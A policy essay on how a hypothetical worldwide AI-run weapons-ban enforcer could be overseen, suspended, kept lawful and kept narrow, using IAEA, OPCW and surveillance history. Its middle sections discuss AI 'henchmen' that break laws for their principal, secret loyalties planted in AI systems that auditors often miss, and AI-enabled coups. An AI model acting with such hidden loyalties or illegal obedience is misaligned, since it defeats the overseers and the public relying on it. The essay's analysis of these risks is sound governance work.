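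Two international agencies already inspect sites for banned weapons work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each agency's director-general runs its inspections and answers to member governments. Neither agency has a parliament above it or a court where someone harmed by an inspection can complain. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the organisation is not liable if its staff leak confidential information. If an inspector passed the student's research to a competitor, she might get the inspector disciplined but no money from the OPCW.

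At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to report it to the Security Council. This can take years. Iran's secret enrichment work became public in August 2002, but the board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. The inspected state also has some control over who inspects it. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, which its agreement with the agency formally allowed.

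The chemical weapons treaty contains a much stronger power called a challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's council of 41 governments has twelve hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. That takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. By contrast, the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, allows an inspection only if 30 of the 51 governments on its council approve.

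No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, which has been in force since 1997. A state that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, could face a retaliatory inspection, and would strengthen the accused state's position if the inspectors found nothing. An enforcer that flagged suspected violations itself would avoid this problem because no government would have to make the accusation, but then no government would be answerable for a false one.

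Governments have occasionally got around a veto by acting through another body. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The following year, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who was responsible for such attacks in Syria. An enforcer's treaty could provide for this from the start, so that a veto in one body wouldn't prevent another from investigating.

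### Who should be able to switch it off?

If a bare majority of governments can switch off the enforcer, it may fail just when several of them want the weapon it bans. If nobody can switch it off, voters have permanently lost control of it. Between these extremes, making the enforcer harder to switch off reduces the first risk and increases the second.

Suppose that fifteen governments vote once a year on whether to suspend the enforcer. When it is working properly, each has a 30 per cent chance of voting to suspend it anyway, perhaps because it wants the weapon or resents the surveillance. When the enforcer has been abusing its powers, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the governments decide independently, the results are:

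| Votes needed to suspend | Chance of stopping a sound enforcer in one year | Chance of stopping an abusive one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 5% | 99.6% |
| 10 of 15 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.01% | 65% |
| 15 of 15 | Almost zero | 4% |

Under simple majority rule, the fifteen governments would have about a 40 per cent chance of suspending a sound enforcer at least once in ten years. Requiring a two-thirds majority of ten votes cuts this to under 4 per cent and still stops most abuses, so it looks much better than a simple majority or unanimity. But governments often vote in blocs, and if six of them benefited from the abuse, the other nine could not reach ten votes on their own.

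If suspending the enforcer took a two-thirds vote and each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, the smallest two-thirds of members could suspend it while representing only about 8 per cent of the world's people. If votes were weighted by population, India and China would together hold more than a third, enough to block suspension. The treaty could require two-thirds of both members and population, but that would make suspension harder than under either rule alone.

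A sunset clause would end the enforcer's powers on a set date unless its supporters won a vote to renew them. The Security Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so any permanent member could veto lifting them, and the broad trade sanctions lasted until 2003. With an end date, any permanent member could have vetoed renewal instead. A sunset clause therefore protects well against abuse, but it does little to stop a government that plans to build the weapon as soon as the enforcer's powers lapse.

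The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a more unusual default. If a party complained of a serious breach, the UN's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single veto could defeat that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. So even a rule with a clear default may not work if powerful states refuse to recognise the outcome.

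As with the shared keys, pausing one intervention should be easier than suspending the whole enforcer. One court or a few governments could pause the student's detention. Suspending the enforcer could require ten of fifteen votes, and the ban would remain in force, upheld by ordinary police and inspectors. Ending the ban would make the weapon legal, so it could require twelve votes on two occasions two years apart. The gap would prevent governments from ending the ban during a crisis. As with challenge inspections, no government should vote on an intervention in its own territory. Otherwise a small group could protect its own weapons programme by pausing one intervention after another.

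The more ambitious idea in *AGI and Lock-in* is an institution that stays stable against everything except endorsed changes, such as those made by voting. An enforcer designed this way would have to judge whether a vote was genuine, for example if a government had jailed the opposition first or a new country had joined the electorate. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution facing an unfamiliar question could start a fresh copy of an AI system that holds the founders' original values and ask it to decide. This would keep the answers consistent but let long-dead founders decide which living people's votes count. Courts outside the enforcer should certify the vote, and the treaty should let voters change the certification rules.

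The same paper points out that founders could secure an institution for a few decades and gradually extend that period, rather than make it permanent at once. This could suit a cautious legislature, which could begin with a short trial. But the paper also notes that there might be no clear moment when the institution becomes locked in. Voters could approve a dozen modest extensions without ever voting on whether to make the enforcer permanent.

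### Refusing unlawful orders

A vote to suspend the enforcer has no effect if the enforcer obeys someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes government work should be "law-following AIs", which rigorously follow a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, explains that the idea draws on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law.

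O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which is loyal only to its principal and breaks the law whenever this helps the principal and the risk of discovery is low enough. Human officials sometimes behave this way too, but fear of prison restrains them even when their superiors want the law broken. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI systems from certain government roles unless the systems could be shown to follow the law. They also suggest that courts could cancel orders issued by henchmen, and that the government could be required to use chips that run only certified systems.

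*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that loyalty matters so much because people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases, according to a source Bostrom cites. But an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could remove this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties planted in them, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

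*AGI and Lock-in* describes the same change as a source of stability, because a regime whose essential work was done by AI systems would no longer have to fear a rebellion by its own supporters. If an enforcer did not depend on generals, a rogue general could not disable the ban, but a conscientious one could not stop a tyrant by refusing orders either. Requiring the AI system to refuse unlawful orders would partly replace that safeguard, provided auditors could confirm that the system had no hidden loyalty. In today's tests, auditors often fail to find such loyalties.

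A worldwide enforcer would also need to know which law to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about the United States, which has one constitution. The student's detention might be lawful under the enforcer's treaty and unlawful in the country where it happened. The *Kadi* judgments show that courts may insist on their own standards even against a Security Council decision. The treaty would have to specify which law prevails, but many national courts would reject any rule that put the treaty above fundamental rights.

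Somebody must also interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an enforcer relying on its own reading might act on radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for an AI to predict what a court would decide, as long as the prediction ignores the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. They acknowledge that many legal questions about executive power never reach a court, and questions about a secret enforcer rarely would. If the enforcer had to accept the interpretation of the government that ran it, that government could make almost any order lawful.

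Obedience to courts could also concentrate power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following AI at once. They suggest a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such cases first. An enforcer's treaty could require similar panels drawn from many countries, which would make the judges harder to bribe or threaten in advance.

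An enforcer that obeyed every law could still do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. In many countries a police officer may watch anyone on a public street, and lawmakers could accept this because no force could watch everyone. An AI enforcer could watch everyone without breaking any law. It would also enforce a ban on opposition parties if a legislature passed one in the name of weapons security.

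### When the overseers are captured

Overseers can come under the control of the people they are supposed to check. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general. It accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani said that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Members used their formal oversight powers to dismiss him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so a supermajority rule would not have helped him. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but a successor already had his job.

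Having more overseers may not help if they answer to the same government, as the three Soviet briefcases illustrate. A democratic constitution doesn't guarantee that the checks work either. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and a policing platform in China. They found that similar features enabled authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. One such feature was human checks that had no effect because users ignored the rules.

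They also found that central systems run by the executive, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Splitting a system among many agencies and companies meant each could treat accountability as somebody else's job. The comparison covers only six systems, chosen partly because public information about them was available, so it can't establish how common these failures are. But it gives good reason to doubt that dividing an enforcer among several bodies would be enough to hold it to account.

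The damage would depend on what the captured overseers could make the enforcer do. If they could only stop the enforcer, they could let a friendly government build the banned weapon, which might be catastrophic. If they could also direct it, they could add protest organisers to its list of suspects. The treaty should therefore let overseers narrow or suspend the enforcer's powers but never extend them. Any extension should require a slow public process in each member state. Bostrom's own argument supports a narrow mandate, one that would cover preparing a plague but not organising a strike. He says his hypothesis favours the power to suppress only what a very large supermajority of the population strongly condemns.

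This limit wouldn't stop selective enforcement. Captured overseers could suspend every intervention against their allies and leave the rest in force, so that the enforcer disarmed only their rivals. The treaty could require the overseers to publish the number of suspensions for each country, though not the details. A rival government that saw forty suspensions for one country and none for another would have good grounds to demand an inquiry.

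### The case against building it

Some critics would reject all these rules because they think no safeguard can make such surveillance acceptable. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might follow the law scrupulously for years. But Sanchez warns that "such an architecture of surveillance, once established, would be difficult to dismantle", and that it could one day come under the control of people who used it out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

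This argument is strong because a tyrant would need the safeguards to fail only once, under any future government. If the chance of capture were just 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 39 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century. Whoever captured an enforcer with overwhelming military power might then keep control of it permanently. Bostrom mentions that a world authority could keep its own nuclear arsenal as a buffer against states that tried to break out, so a captured enforcer might have the weapons it denied to everyone else.

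Surveillance could also weaken the people who make oversight work. An opposition needs to organise before it is popular, and a journalist needs sources who believe nobody can identify them. Bostrom himself lists the danger that people who feel they are always "on the record" become more guarded and conventional. Voters could get out of the habit of using their powers over the enforcer, even if they formally kept them all.

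The firmest critics argue that people who can never speak or read without a machine analysing what they do have lost something important, even if no one abuses the system, the machine never makes a mistake and no official ever sees the results. Staying doesn't count as consent, because a worldwide system leaves people nowhere else to go. Better auditing doesn't answer this objection. A supporter can only reply that the alternative is worse. That reply requires evidence that a catastrophe is likely and that nothing less intrusive would prevent it, which Bostrom doesn't claim to have.

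Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation, and that expanded surveillance could add to their number even if its designers meant well. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence, and if an enforcer caught 99 per cent of plotters, it would have to make them a hundred times more numerous before as many escaped as would have without it, but if it caught only half, doubling their number would be enough.

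Bostrom replies to Sanchez that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it could pre-empt a more dangerous one that a frightened government would build in a crisis. He adds that even if it increased the risk somewhat, the protection might be worth it. Waiting until the threat is clear could mean starting too late, since such a system would take years to build. States also do not reliably act once a danger is obvious. They lived with the threat of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and achieved only limited disarmament.

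The reply works only if a government would otherwise be likely enough to build the crisis system. Suppose a careful system has a 10 per cent chance of ending in tyranny and a crisis system has a 40 per cent chance. If the careful system always prevents the crisis system, building it reduces the overall risk only when the chance that a government would otherwise build the crisis system is above 25 per cent. If it prevents the crisis system only half the time, that threshold rises to roughly 50 per cent.

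American history suggests that setting up a careful surveillance system can fail to pre-empt a less careful one. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after revelations of abuse, as a lawful way to authorise secret surveillance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised interception that bypassed the court. The public learned of it only in December 2005, and Congress later legalised much of the practice in the law that created Section 702. The older system did give officials and judges a legal standard to appeal to, which helped bring the programme back under the court. But it didn't stop a frightened government from building a less careful system beside it, and a worldwide enforcer would have given that government far greater capabilities.

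### Watching materials instead of people

A narrower enforcer could monitor dangerous materials, equipment and sites instead of whole populations. It might track enriched uranium, the ingredients of nerve agents, orders for hazardous DNA and the laboratories that handle deadly viruses. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that people no longer bought their own synthesis machines.

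This would probably produce far fewer wrongful flags. Suppose the enforcer watched 100,000 sites and wrongly flagged one in a thousand because their ordinary work looked suspicious. That would be 100 sites, compared with 80,000 people in the earlier example. Inspectors could visit all 100 within weeks. Each site would have an owner, records and a lawyer, so ordinary regulators and courts could handle most disputes.

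The student would still attract attention, because the enforcer would see her two supplier orders and perhaps the machine booking. But it would have no information about her flights or her family. It could hold the second order until someone called her supervisor, who would explain that the first supplier had run out. She would lose a few days' work but would not be detained.

The protection this gave would vary by weapon. It would work best for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Chemical weapons are harder to control this way because some of the chemicals have peaceful uses on a huge scale. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but Syrian forces have also used it as a weapon. Biological weapons are the hardest to control, because a small sample can multiply and much of the equipment is common in ordinary laboratories.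 Bostrom warns that restrictions on materials fail completely when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass, metal and batteries in his story of easily made nuclear bombs. He therefore considers narrow measures a sensible start, but possibly only a temporary protection.

That seems the right order, because a government that has not yet secured the uranium, the dangerous viruses and the DNA suppliers has little basis for claiming it needs to watch everyone. If a discovery later made mass killing possible with household materials, the narrower enforcer would not be enough, and legislators would have very little time to make the choice Bostrom describes. But for the weapons that already exist, a narrow enforcer could provide much of the protection and would be much less useful to anyone who took control of it.

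The difference would last only if the narrow enforcer could not easily become a broad one. A legislature could require a separate vote before the enforcer received any new kind of data, and set an expiry date for each addition. A government could still widen the enforcer's powers in an afternoon if it already received airline records and had merely promised not to search them. If it had no connection to those records, a government would need months to build one, and engineers and airlines would notice.
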